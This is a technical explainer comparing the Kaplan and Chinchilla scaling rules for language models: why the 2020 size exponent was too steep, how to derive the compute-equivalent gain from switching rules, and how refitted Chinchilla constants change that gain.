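The 2020 batch size of 524,288 tokens is too large for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters trains on about 100 million tokens, which is only about 200 updates. With so few updates, it performs badly. The best choice at a low compute budget is therefore an even smaller model, which gets more updates because it can train on more tokens.

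Kaplan and colleagues corrected for the batch size by calculation. They also warned that they might have failed to tune some important setting, and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

Porian and colleagues used 642 training runs on small models to search for good settings, then fitted power laws to extend the results to larger models. The next table shows some of the settings, with the number of updates calculated for 20 tokens per parameter.

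| Parameters | Tuned batch size | Tuned learning rate | Updates with the 2020 batch size | Updates with the tuned batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 41,000 tokens | 0.013 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 108 million | 328,000 tokens | 0.0047 | 4,100 | 6,600 |
| 220 million | 524,000 tokens | 0.0038 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 901 million | 1.3 million tokens | 0.0024 | 34,000 | 14,000 |

The 2020 batch size is right for a model with about 220 million parameters, but nearly 13 times too large for the smallest one.

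Small batches also need a higher value of β2, a setting of the optimizer AdamW. AdamW scales its updates using an average of recent squared gradients (a gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter), and β2 determines how far back the average goes. At 0.95 it covers roughly the last 20 updates, and at 0.99 roughly the last 100. Gradients from small batches are noisier, so the average has to cover more of them. When the team tried only 0.95, small batches performed poorly, and the best batch sizes for the smallest models no longer fit the trend.

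The exponent on RefinedWeb fell to 0.497 when the batch size, learning rate and β2 were adjusted for each model size. This result should be compared with the 0.602 from the shorter-warmup experiment, because both experiments had almost no decay. Tuning therefore lowered the exponent by about 0.105, compared with 0.129 for counting the last layer and 0.104 for shortening the warmup. The final power law, extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

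The team chose the settings using runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favor the Chinchilla rule. They checked this by estimating the loss that each model would reach with ideal settings at other ratios. The exponent changed by less than 0.032 and moved further from the Kaplan rule. They also tried 12 other combinations of batch size and learning rate on the largest model, and all gave a higher loss than the settings from the power laws.

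Plotting the lowest loss against compute can reveal poor tuning, but it is important to count compute correctly first. At the smallest budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5, while at the largest they made little difference. With the 2020 settings, the loss is too high and the compute figure is too low. These errors nearly cancel, so the curve almost coincides with the fully corrected one, even though the exponent for model size is 0.835 with the 2020 settings and 0.497 after correction.

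### Deriving the small-model exponent

Assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, Pearce and Song worked out mathematically what a team would find if it studied small models and left embeddings out of the parameter count.

Let N be the number of parameters with embeddings and M the number without. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside its embedding table. If the ratio of width to layers stays the same as models grow, M is proportional to the cube of the width. The embedding table grows only in proportion to the width, and so to the cube root of M:

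N = M + ω × M^(1/3)

The constant ω depends on the vocabulary and the shape of the model. It is about 47,500 for DeepMind's models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. A model with 1 billion non-embedding parameters therefore has about 47 million embedding parameters, while one with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 4.7 million embedding parameters.

The next step is to put this into the loss formula. A team that leaves out embeddings calculates compute as 6MD, but the loss still depends on all the parameters:

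L = E + A / (M + ω × M^(1/3))^α + B / D^β

Now suppose the team makes M 1% larger and D 1% smaller, so that 6MD stays the same. The total number of parameters, N, rises by less than 1%, because the embedding table grows more slowly than the rest of the model. It rises by s percent, where:

s = (M + ω × M^(1/3) / 3) / (M + ω × M^(1/3))

The condition for the best split is the same as before except for this factor:

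s × α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In a very large model s is close to 1, which gives the ordinary Chinchilla result. In a very small one it is close to 1/3. Between these extremes s changes with model size, so the best M is no longer a power law in compute. It has a local exponent, g, which is the slope of the curve at a particular model size:

1/g = 1 − (1/β) × (x + ω/9)/(x + ω/3) + ((1 + α)/β) × (x + ω/3)/(x + ω), where x = M^(2/3)

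The following values use α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, from a refit of the Chinchilla data by the research group Epoch AI.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of all parameters | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

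The exponent is highest around 1 million parameters, where s is rising. In that range, each increase in M adds more to the total than the one before, so the best split shifts toward larger models. Above 100 million parameters, the exponent falls toward 0.51, the value for a parameter count that includes embeddings.

Pearce and Song then simulated the 2020 study. They used the formula to generate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings. They then found the best model at each compute budget and fitted a single power law to the results. The exponent was 0.78 with the Epoch AI constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the Kaplan rule's 0.73. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the fit averages over a curve that is much steeper in the middle of the range than at the top.

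They also trained five real models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters including embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they did not. This shows the effect clearly, but on a very small scale. The models used passages of only 16 tokens, and the largest was less than six times the size of the smallest.

The same simulation also helps explain why loss falls with compute at different rates in the 2020 and 2022 papers. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^−0.057 in their runs with a fixed batch size. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the irreducible level falls as about C^−0.155, or C^−0.178 with the Epoch AI constants. When Pearce and Song left out embeddings and fitted the whole loss, as Kaplan and colleagues had, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069. The two papers' exponents describe different quantities,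 so comparing them directly is misleading.

### How the two explanations compare

The two studies agree that the way of counting compute raised the exponent, that learning rates need tuning for each model size, and that decay has little effect on the best split. They disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting, which explains all of the difference between 0.50 and 0.73 in Pearce and Song's simulation but 0.13 of a total difference of 0.34 in the experiments by Porian and colleagues.

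Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Pearce and Song had a smaller gap to explain because 0.73 already includes the 2020 correction for batch size. But they did not examine warmup length. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 with tuned settings and the 2020 counting method and warmup. Their step-by-step results suggest that counting and warmup each account for roughly half of the gap between 0.50 and 0.72.

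The experiments are better evidence about the size of each effect. They used about as much compute as the 2020 study and about a thousand times as much as the five small models. The simulation also applies the Chinchilla formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The smallest simulated model has about 0.4 million parameters with embeddings, while the smallest in DeepMind's list has 44 million. But the derivation shows how the bias depends on model size, which the experiments alone do not.

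Differences in training text seem to matter little, since the final exponents on the two datasets are 0.518 and 0.497. DeepSeek got a higher exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for the compute used.

### What later studies add

Tuning turned out to matter even more than these studies suggested. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. They could not find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 random combinations of settings per model size. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the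 combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. This is compatible with the earlier results, because they tested how well a law predicts loss, not whether it gives the right split between parameters and tokens. Laws can fit well with either count and still give different exponents for model size. The fit for the 2020 settings, for example, had an R² of 0.999. Similarly, decay greatly improved their predictions of loss but has little effect on the best split.

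Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula, which the simulation uses, makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small for its amount of data. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to an additional power. This doesn't change the condition for the best split, so Pearce and Song's derivation still works, but the fitted constants and local exponents would be different.

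The formula's exponent looks more reliable within the range of DeepMind's data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares the formula with two statistical methods that do not assume a particular formula. Both methods fit the data better, but their exponents for model size are close to the formula's 0.51.

Published scaling laws are often hard to check for mistakes like those of 2020. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers, found that most leave out details needed to reproduce the results, and proposed a checklist for authors. To check an allocation rule, a reader needs at least the definition of N, how compute was counted, the warmup length, and the batch size and learning rate for each model.

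### Why the exponent failed at larger budgets

The problems in the 2020 measurement all shrink as models grow. In the 2024 experiments, the last layer accounts for about 90% of the smallest models' compute but 8% of the largest model's. A warmup of 1.57 billion tokens can be longer than a small model's whole training run, but it is about 0.1% of Chinchilla's. Larger models are also less sensitive to optimizer settings.

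The exponent of 0.73 therefore fairly described models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with a fixed warmup and measured without their embeddings. It was steep because the problems shrank across the range of the experiments. Extending the power law assumed that it would stay as steep once they had gone, which there was no reason to expect. Extrapolating from 10^20 FLOPs, near the top of the 2020 range, to Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 with an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model about seven times larger.

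## How to calculate the gain, and why it nearly vanishes around 10^19 to 10^20 FLOPs

To find out how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes, treat it as the old method in the compute-equivalent gain, and the best split between parameters and tokens as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that gives this gain for any budget. They call it M(C), where C is the compute spent under the Kaplan rule. (From here on, M is the gain and not a parameter count.)

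### What the calculation assumes

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any models to find this gain. They assume that the loss formula from the Chinchilla paper, with its published constants, is exactly right:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Two developers train the same kind of model on the same kind of text and differ only in how they divide their compute between parameters (N) and tokens (D). One follows the Kaplan rule. The other uses the split that minimizes the formula's loss, which is more than 20 tokens per parameter at large budgets. The same method works with other fitted constants, but the gain will be different.

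Under this assumption, the Kaplan rule can match the best split but never beat it, so M is always at least 1. A gain of 1.01 therefore means that the two rules give practically the same result at that budget, and it isn't evidence that the Chinchilla rule is 1% better.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the same gain by a different method. They took a loss formula from each paper, found the lowest loss possible for a given compute budget under the Kaplan formula, and calculated how much compute it would take to reach that loss under the Chinchilla formula. They got a gain of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019) and 4 for models on the scale of PaLM (Google's 540-billion-parameter model).

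This method can mislead because the two formulas describe different text, tokenized differently. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Part of the difference between the two predicted losses may therefore be unrelated to the split between parameters and tokens. Using one formula for both developers avoids this problem.

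### Step 1: the loss under the Kaplan rule

The Kaplan rule, with the whole budget in the formula, is:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.73

Since (8.64 × 10^19)^0.73 is about 3.58 × 10^14, this simplifies to:

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73

The number of tokens follows from C = 6ND:

D = C / (6N) = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

The next step is to put both into the loss formula. The exponents multiply, so the loss from limited size falls as C to the power 0.34 × 0.73 = 0.2482, and the loss from limited data as C to the power 0.28 × 0.27 = 0.0756:

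L = 1.69 + 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

The formulas here show rounded numbers, but the results were calculated with unrounded ones, because a small error in an exponent leads to a larger error in the result when C is as large as 10^23.

### Step 2: the loss under the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the best split from the loss formula. With the published constants it is:

N = 1.34 × (C/6)^0.4516

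D = 0.744 × (C/6)^0.5484

In this case both parts of the loss fall at the same rate, because 0.34 × 0.4516 and 0.28 × 0.5484 are both 0.1535. The loss from limited size is 367.5 × (C/6)^−0.1535 and the loss from limited data is 446.2 × (C/6)^−0.1535. Adding them and taking the 6 out of the bracket gives:

L = 1.69 + 1,071/C^0.1535

### Step 3: the compute that the best split needs

The last formula gives the loss for a known budget. The gain requires the reverse, the budget for a known loss. Solving for C gives:

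C = (1,071 / (L − 1.69))^6.51 = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.51

The exponent 6.51 is 1 divided by 0.1535. It is large because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute lowers the part of the loss above 1.69 by only about 30%. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute. If the part above 1.69 is 1% larger, the corresponding compute is about 6.3% smaller.

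### Step 4: divide

The gain is the Kaplan developer's budget divided by the result of step 3, with the loss from step 1 in place of L:

M(C) = C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.51 / (5.4 × 10^19)

The irreducible loss of 1.69 is the same for both developers, so it cancels out of the comparison.

### One budget worked in full

Take a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. The Kaplan rule gives 7.77 billion parameters and 21.5 billion tokens, as in the earlier comparison of the two rules. The two parts of the loss are:

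406.4 / (7.77 × 10^9)^0.34 ≈ 0.176

410.7 / (2.15 × 10^10)^0.28 ≈ 0.526

Together they come to 0.702, so the loss is 2.392. The best split reaches this loss with:

5.4 × 10^19 / 0.702^6.51 ≈ 5.4 × 10^20 FLOPs

The gain is 10^21 divided by 5.4 × 10^20, or about 1.85.

We can check the result by calculating the loss for the lower-compute run. For 5.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, the best split is about 1.38 billion parameters and 65 billion tokens. The loss from limited size is 0.317 and the loss from limited data is 0.385, which also add up to 0.702. The developer using this split therefore gets an equally good model with a little over half the other developer's compute and less than a fifth of the parameters.

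### The gain depends only on the size ratio

A shorter method gives the same result and also shows why the gain behaves as it does. Let the size ratio r be the number of parameters under the Kaplan rule divided by the best number for the same budget. At 10^21 FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gives 7.77 billion parameters and the best number is 1.82 billion, so r is 4.26.

At the best split of compute between model size and data, α times the loss from limited size equals β times the loss from limited data. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, limited size accounts for β/(α + β), or 45%, of the loss above 1.69, and limited data accounts for the other 55%.

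Now make the model r times as large. At the same budget it trains on only 1/r of the tokens. The loss from limited size changes by a factor of r^−α, and the loss from limited data by a factor of r^β. The total above 1.69 is therefore multiplied by:

(β × r^−α + α × r^β) / (α + β)

Step 3 converts a ratio of losses into a ratio of budgets by raising it to the power 6.51, which is (α + β)/(αβ). The gain is:

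M = [(β × r^−α + α × r^β) / (α + β)]^((α + β)/(αβ))

With the published exponents this becomes:

M = (0.4516 × r^−0.34 + 0.5484 × r^0.28)^6.51

For r = 4.26, the expression in brackets is 0.276 + 0.823 = 1.099, and 1.099^6.51 is about 1.85, as before.

The budget and the constants A and B (406.4 and 410.7) affect the gain only through r. The constants affect r because they determine the best model size.

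Close to r = 1 the formula becomes simpler still. Write x for ln r, the natural logarithm of the size ratio, and expand both powers up to the squared term:

β × r^−α ≈ β × (1 − αx + α²x²/2)

α × r^β ≈ α × (1 + βx + β²x²/2)

When the two are added, −αβx and +αβx cancel. Dividing by α + β leaves 1 + αβx²/2, and raising this to the power (α + β)/(αβ) gives:

ln M ≈ ((α + β)/2) × (ln r)² = 0.31 × (ln r)²

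Because the first-order terms cancel, a small error in model size wastes almost no compute. Making the model 10% too large wastes about 0.3%. The next table shows how the waste grows as the model gets further from the optimal size, whether too large or too small.

| Error in model size | Gain if the model is too large | Gain if the model is too small | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
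| 2 times | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 times | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| 5 times | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The approximation is good when the model size is off by up to a factor of about three, but overestimates the wasted compute beyond that. It also treats models that are too small and too large alike, though a model that is far too small wastes somewhat more compute than one that is too large by the same factor.

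The 2020 paper contains a similar result, although its loss equation has a different form. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute. The Chinchilla formula gives about 8% more for 0.6 times the best size and 21% more for 2.2 times. The two papers give different best sizes, but in both, missing the best size by a factor of two adds little to the compute needed.

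### The gain from 10^16 to 10^23 FLOPs

The table applies the method to eight compute budgets. Each row's budget is the compute the developer uses under the Kaplan rule. The fifth column shows how much higher the loss is under the Kaplan rule than under the best split of the same budget.

| Budget in FLOPs | Parameters, Kaplan rule | Parameters, best split | Size ratio r | Extra loss | Gain M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
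| 10^16 | 1.7 million | 10 million | 0.17 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| 10^17 | 9.3 million | 28 million | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 10^18 | 50 million | 81 million | 0.62 | 0.020 | 1.07 |
| 10^19 | 269 million | 228 million | 1.18 | 0.002 | 1.01 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 0.64 billion | 2.2 | 0.028 | 1.22 |
| 10^21 | 7.8 billion | 1.8 billion | 4.3 | 0.063 | 1.85 |
| 10^22 | 42 billion | 5.2 billion | 8.1 | 0.093 | 3.4 |
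| 10^23 | 224 billion | 14.6 billion | 15.3 | 0.112 | 7.3 |

(A reader who starts from the rounded formula N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and takes D from C = 6ND will get 7.2 in the last row.)

The gain falls almost to 1 near 10^19 FLOPs and then rises faster and faster. By 10^23 FLOPs, the loss is 0.427 above the irreducible level under the Kaplan rule and 0.315 above it under the best split. The ratio of these two figures is 1.36, and raising it to the power 6.51 gives a gain of about 7, even though the losses differ by only 0.112.

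The last row compares the Kaplan rule with the best split according to the loss formula. A developer who used 20 tokens per parameter instead would save slightly less. By the same formula, that developer would need about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs to match the 224-billion-parameter model, a gain of about 6.5.

### Why the gain almost disappears

The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas for model size cross at about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, where both give about 174 million parameters and 5.3 billion tokens. A developer with that compute budget would train the same model under either rule, so switching saves no compute.

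The two rules cross where they do because both teams had measurements between roughly 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their rule to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size it recommends at about 10^20 FLOPs. The smallest budget in DeepMind's equal-compute experiments was 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Both teams were looking for the best size of similar transformers trained largely on web text, so each power law had to pass fairly close to the right answer in the shared range, whatever its slope. The simulation by Pearce and Song also suggests that the two sets of results are roughly consistent within the range of the 2020 study.

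Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the recommended model size by 5.4 under the Kaplan rule and by 2.8 under the best split, so the ratio of the two sizes, r, grows by a factor of about 1.9. At 10 times the compute at which the two rules cross, r is 1.9. It is 3.6 at 100 times that compute and 6.8 at 1,000 times.

This growth has little effect at first because the optimum is flat. Within a factor of ten of the crossing on either side, from about 5.5 × 10^17 to 5.5 × 10^19 FLOPs, the gain stays below 1.14. After that it accelerates, since ln M grows roughly with the square of ln r. For a quick estimate, let d be the number of tenfold steps between the budget and the crossing:

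M ≈ e^(0.127 × d²)

For 10^20 FLOPs, d is 1.26 and the shortcut gives 1.22, the same as the full formula. For 10^21 FLOPs, d is 2.26 and the shortcut gives 1.92, slightly above the correct 1.85. The shortcut is unsuitable for larger budgets, and at 10^23 FLOPs it gives about 10.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the two loss curves as first converging and then diverging. The formula from step 1 shows why. Under the best split, the loss above 1.69 falls as C^−0.154, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under the Kaplan rule, it is the sum of two power laws, so switching rules does more than change an exponent. The part from limited model size falls as C^−0.248 and makes up 71% of the total at 10^16 FLOPs, so the Kaplan curve is steeper than the line at first and approaches it from above. The part from limited data falls as C^−0.076 and makes up 87% of the total at 10^23 FLOPs, where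 the curve is flatter than the line and moves away from it. The two touch at the crossing, where their slopes are equal.

### Telling the rules apart by their losses

A developer who tested both rules at this scale would probably see no difference. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model's loss varies by roughly 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. According to the Chinchilla formula, the extra loss under the Kaplan rule is smaller than this variation for all budgets from about 10^18 to 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. At 10^19 FLOPs, the extra loss is about a tenth of the variation. At 10^20 FLOPs it is 0.028, so a comparison of one run under each rule could still favor the wrong rule.

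Someone who tested the new rule only at 10^19 FLOPs would therefore see little reason to adopt it, although the same change would cut the compute needed by a factor of seven at 10^23 FLOPs. A comparison at one small budget doesn't show how quickly the gain grows with scale.

Experiments of this size can still reveal the better rule, but they have to locate the best model size, not just compare two sizes near it. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with equal-compute curves, where the clearly higher losses of models far from the optimum show roughly where the lowest point is. When they repeated the analysis on random subsets of their data, the exponent for model size mostly fell between 0.462 and 0.534, which is a fairly wide range but well below Kaplan's 0.73.

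Ho and colleagues had a related problem with historical data: their statistical model could not easily distinguish Kaplan's exponents from Chinchilla's. They plotted the loss that each paper predicts for a given training compute, and found that the two curves have similar slopes from about 10^18 or 10^19 FLOPs up to 10^22. They suggest that this similarity explains the difficulty, since around 80% of the models in their dataset with known training compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs.

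### Is the meeting point at 10^19 or 10^20?

Forethought, a research organization, describes the two rules as "approximately equivalent" at 10^20 FLOPs in its summary of these results. This is a rough reading of the curve. A developer following the Kaplan rule at that budget would, by the formula, train a model 2.2 times the best size and use 22% more compute than necessary. The gain is smallest at 5.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than a tenth of that budget.

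The exact crossing depends on which Chinchilla method the developer uses and whether they put the whole budget or half of it into the Kaplan formula. The Chinchilla paper's other two methods give somewhat larger models than its loss formula does. For example, the method based on training curves gives a best size of 400 million parameters for 1.92 × 10^19 FLOPs, where the Kaplan rule gives 434 million. The table shows where the rules cross in each case.

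| Reading of the Kaplan rule | Crossing with the loss formula's best split | Crossing with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | 5.5 × 10^18 FLOPs | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs |
| Half budget | 3.4 × 10^19 FLOPs | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs |

All four crossings lie between about 5 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, so the rules meet somewhere in this range. A crossing at 10^20 is defensible only with the half-budget reading and a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, and Gundlach and colleagues made a different calculation.

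The choice between the whole and the half budget has a much larger effect above the crossing. Half the budget gives a model about 40% smaller, so every size ratio in the main table shrinks by the same proportion:

| Budget in FLOPs | Gain, whole budget | Gain, half budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 10^20 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 10^21 | 1.85 | 1.3 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

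The gain at 10^23 FLOPs is therefore either about 7 or about 4, even though both calculations use the same loss formula and the same 2020 paper. Gundlach and colleagues use the whole budget, while Hoffmann and colleagues, in their direct comparison at 10^21 FLOPs, used a model size that matches the half budget. Anyone quoting a gain should say which reading it is based on.

### Below the crossing

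The top rows of the main table suggest that the Kaplan rule also wastes compute in very small runs, because it makes the model too small. This result is much less reliable than the rise in the gain at large budgets.

One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues put the Kaplan rule's parameter count, which leaves out embeddings, into a loss formula that counts them, without converting it. This hardly matters above 10^19 FLOPs, but it does matter in tiny models, where most of the parameters are embeddings.

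Pearce and Song's relation between the two counts can be used to correct for this. Suppose a developer applies the Kaplan rule to the compute outside the embeddings, as the 2020 paper does, and the total including embeddings is 10^16 FLOPs. The model has about 0.28 million parameters without embeddings and 3.4 million with them. The best size is still 10 million, so r rises from 0.17 to 0.34, and the gain falls from 2.6 to 1.4. At 10^17 FLOPs, the same correction lowers the gain from 1.5 to about 1.25. The crossing moves only slightly, to about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOPs.

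The other reason is that little data supports the loss formula at this scale. At 10^16 FLOPs, the formula's best model size is 10 million parameters, but the smallest model in DeepMind's list has 44 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also report that their formula fits runs at 10^21 FLOPs and below less well than larger runs. The fit in effect treats many of the small runs as outliers. When they gave those runs more weight, the formula predicted the losses of larger runs poorly.

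The precise gains near the crossing therefore mean little, since the difference between 1.01 and 1.07 is well within the formula's error. The conclusion that the gain is small in this range is more reliable, because it depends mainly on the optimum being flat and the two rules giving similar model sizes.

### A shortcut that fails at 10^23 FLOPs

Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler formula for large budgets, which they recommend from roughly 10^23 FLOPs:

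M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508

At 10^23 FLOPs this gives about 3, whereas the full formula gives about 7. The shortcut comes from dropping the loss from limited size, 28,738/C^0.2482, on the grounds that limited data matters far more when the model is much too large. What remains is a single power of C:

M(C) ≈ C × (20.34/C^0.0756)^6.51 / (5.4 × 10^19)

At 10^23 FLOPs, limited model size adds only 0.056 to the loss, while limited data adds 0.371. Leaving out the 0.056 lowers the part of the loss above 1.69 by 13%. Because the gain depends on that part raised to the power 6.51, a 13% error there becomes an error of about 60% in the gain.

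The shortcut always underestimates the gain at these scales because it leaves out a positive term. At 10^21 FLOPs it gives a gain of about 0.3, which is impossible under the calculation's assumptions because the Kaplan rule would need less compute than the best split. It comes within about 10% of the full formula only near 10^28 FLOPs. The exponent of 0.508 is still useful as an upper limit on growth, since at any budget, ten times more compute multiplies the gain by at most 10^0.508, or about 3.2. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, the full formula gives a factor of only about 2.1.

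## Which loss formula to use

The gain of about 7 at 10^23 FLOPs depends on the printed constants of the Chinchilla loss formula. With these constants, the best ratio at this budget is about 78 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla paper's rule of thumb is about 20. The best model therefore has 14.6 billion parameters instead of about 29 billion, so the Kaplan rule's 224-billion-parameter model looks 15 times too large instead of 8 times. Much of the apparent gain comes from this difference.

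### What went wrong in the original fit

DeepMind did not publish a table of its training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart that plots each run as a dot, with model size and compute on the axes and loss as the color. They converted the chart to a vector file, which stores the position and color of every dot, and read off 245 runs. The color scale has only 256 shades, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01.

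The team then repeated the original fit on 240 of these runs and found two errors in the published version.

The first is rounding. The paper prints the data exponent β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a run on 10^11 tokens, the rounded value makes the loss from limited data about 13% too high.

The second is that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. They later confirmed this.

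Most of the poor fit comes from rounding. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit where higher is better, is 562 with the printed constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit. But the early stop still affects the best model size, as the last row of this table shows.

| Constant | Printed | Unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
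| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10^23 FLOPs | 78 | 51 | 19 | |

The early stop also explains why the original confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. When Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their runs, each refit barely moved from its starting point. Besiroglu and colleagues got an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 training runs.

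### The gain with each set of constants

The method for calculating the gain stays the same. With the refitted constants, the best model size is:

N = 0.1196 × (C/6)^0.5126

For 10^23 FLOPs this gives 29.4 billion parameters, so the size ratio r is 224/29.4, or about 7.6. The gain is:

M = (0.5126 × r^−0.3478 + 0.4874 × r^0.3658)^5.61 ≈ 1.277^5.61 ≈ 3.9

The next table repeats this for other budgets, with the whole budget in the Kaplan formula.

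| Budget in FLOPs | Printed constants | Unrounded constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^20 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 10^21 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

Restoring the missing digits in the exponents lowers the gain at 10^23 FLOPs from 7.3 to 5.6, and the refit lowers it further, to 3.9. The budget at which the two rules agree changes only a little, from 5.5 × 10^18 to about 9 × 10^18 FLOPs.

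The refit changes the gain in two ways that partly offset each other. The best model is twice as large, which halves the size ratio and reduces the gain. The exponents are also larger, so a model of the wrong size wastes more compute, which increases the gain. At a size ratio of 7.6, the gain is 3.2 with the printed exponents and 3.9 with the refitted ones.

The gain therefore depends mainly on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. With the same exponents, the gain at this budget would be 2.7 if the best ratio were 10 instead of 19, and 6.4 if it were 40.

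B has a large standard error, but errors in B and β mostly cancel. A higher β makes the loss from limited data fall faster as data increases, and a higher B raises it back to the level of the observed runs. Changing one constant by its standard error while holding the others fixed would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty. It is better to refit the formula to many resamples of the runs and calculate the gain each time.

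### How well the refit holds up

Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from colors, but imprecise color reading doesn't explain their wider confidence interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, used software to recover 115 runs from a different chart in the original paper, where loss is shown as a position on an axis. The exponent for model size was again about 0.50, and its confidence interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with 0.001 in the original paper.

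The parameter counts may also be a weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues tested three versions of them, and all three gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The reported counts differ from the standard counts by 7.4% on average. If the size ratio were off by that full amount, the gain at 10^23 FLOPs would change by about 9%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, and refitted the formula each time:

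| Change to the parameter counts | Effect on the fit | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by a constant | A changes, α hardly moves | Different level, still flat as compute grows |
| Add or subtract a constant | α ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 | Rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | α changes in inverse proportion | Falls or rises with compute |
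| Add random noise | All constants become less certain | Higher and less certain |

The constants for data, B and β, showed no systematic trend when the team added a constant or changed the range of sizes.

Subtracting a constant from every model's parameter count resembles leaving out the embedding parameters, since both remove a larger share of a small model. In the most extreme case, subtracting about 40 million parameters from every model, when the smallest had 42 million, lowered α to 0.20. With β at 0.37, the exponent for model size would be about 0.65, which is most of the way from 0.51 to the Kaplan rule's 0.73. Ordinary counting errors have a much smaller effect.

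The choice of fitting method matters more. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* compares parabolas fitted at equal compute with a direct fit of the loss formula. It measures wasted compute the same way as this calculation, so a waste of 20% corresponds to a gain of 1/(1 − 0.20), or 1.25. For Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, parabolas put the best number of tokens about 60% too high. That wastes 6.5% of the compute budget, which corresponds to a gain of 1.07. On the Chinchilla data, extended to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, the waste was 37.9% (a gain of 1.61) before the team filtered out unsuitable runs and 12.5% (a gain of 1.14) afterward.

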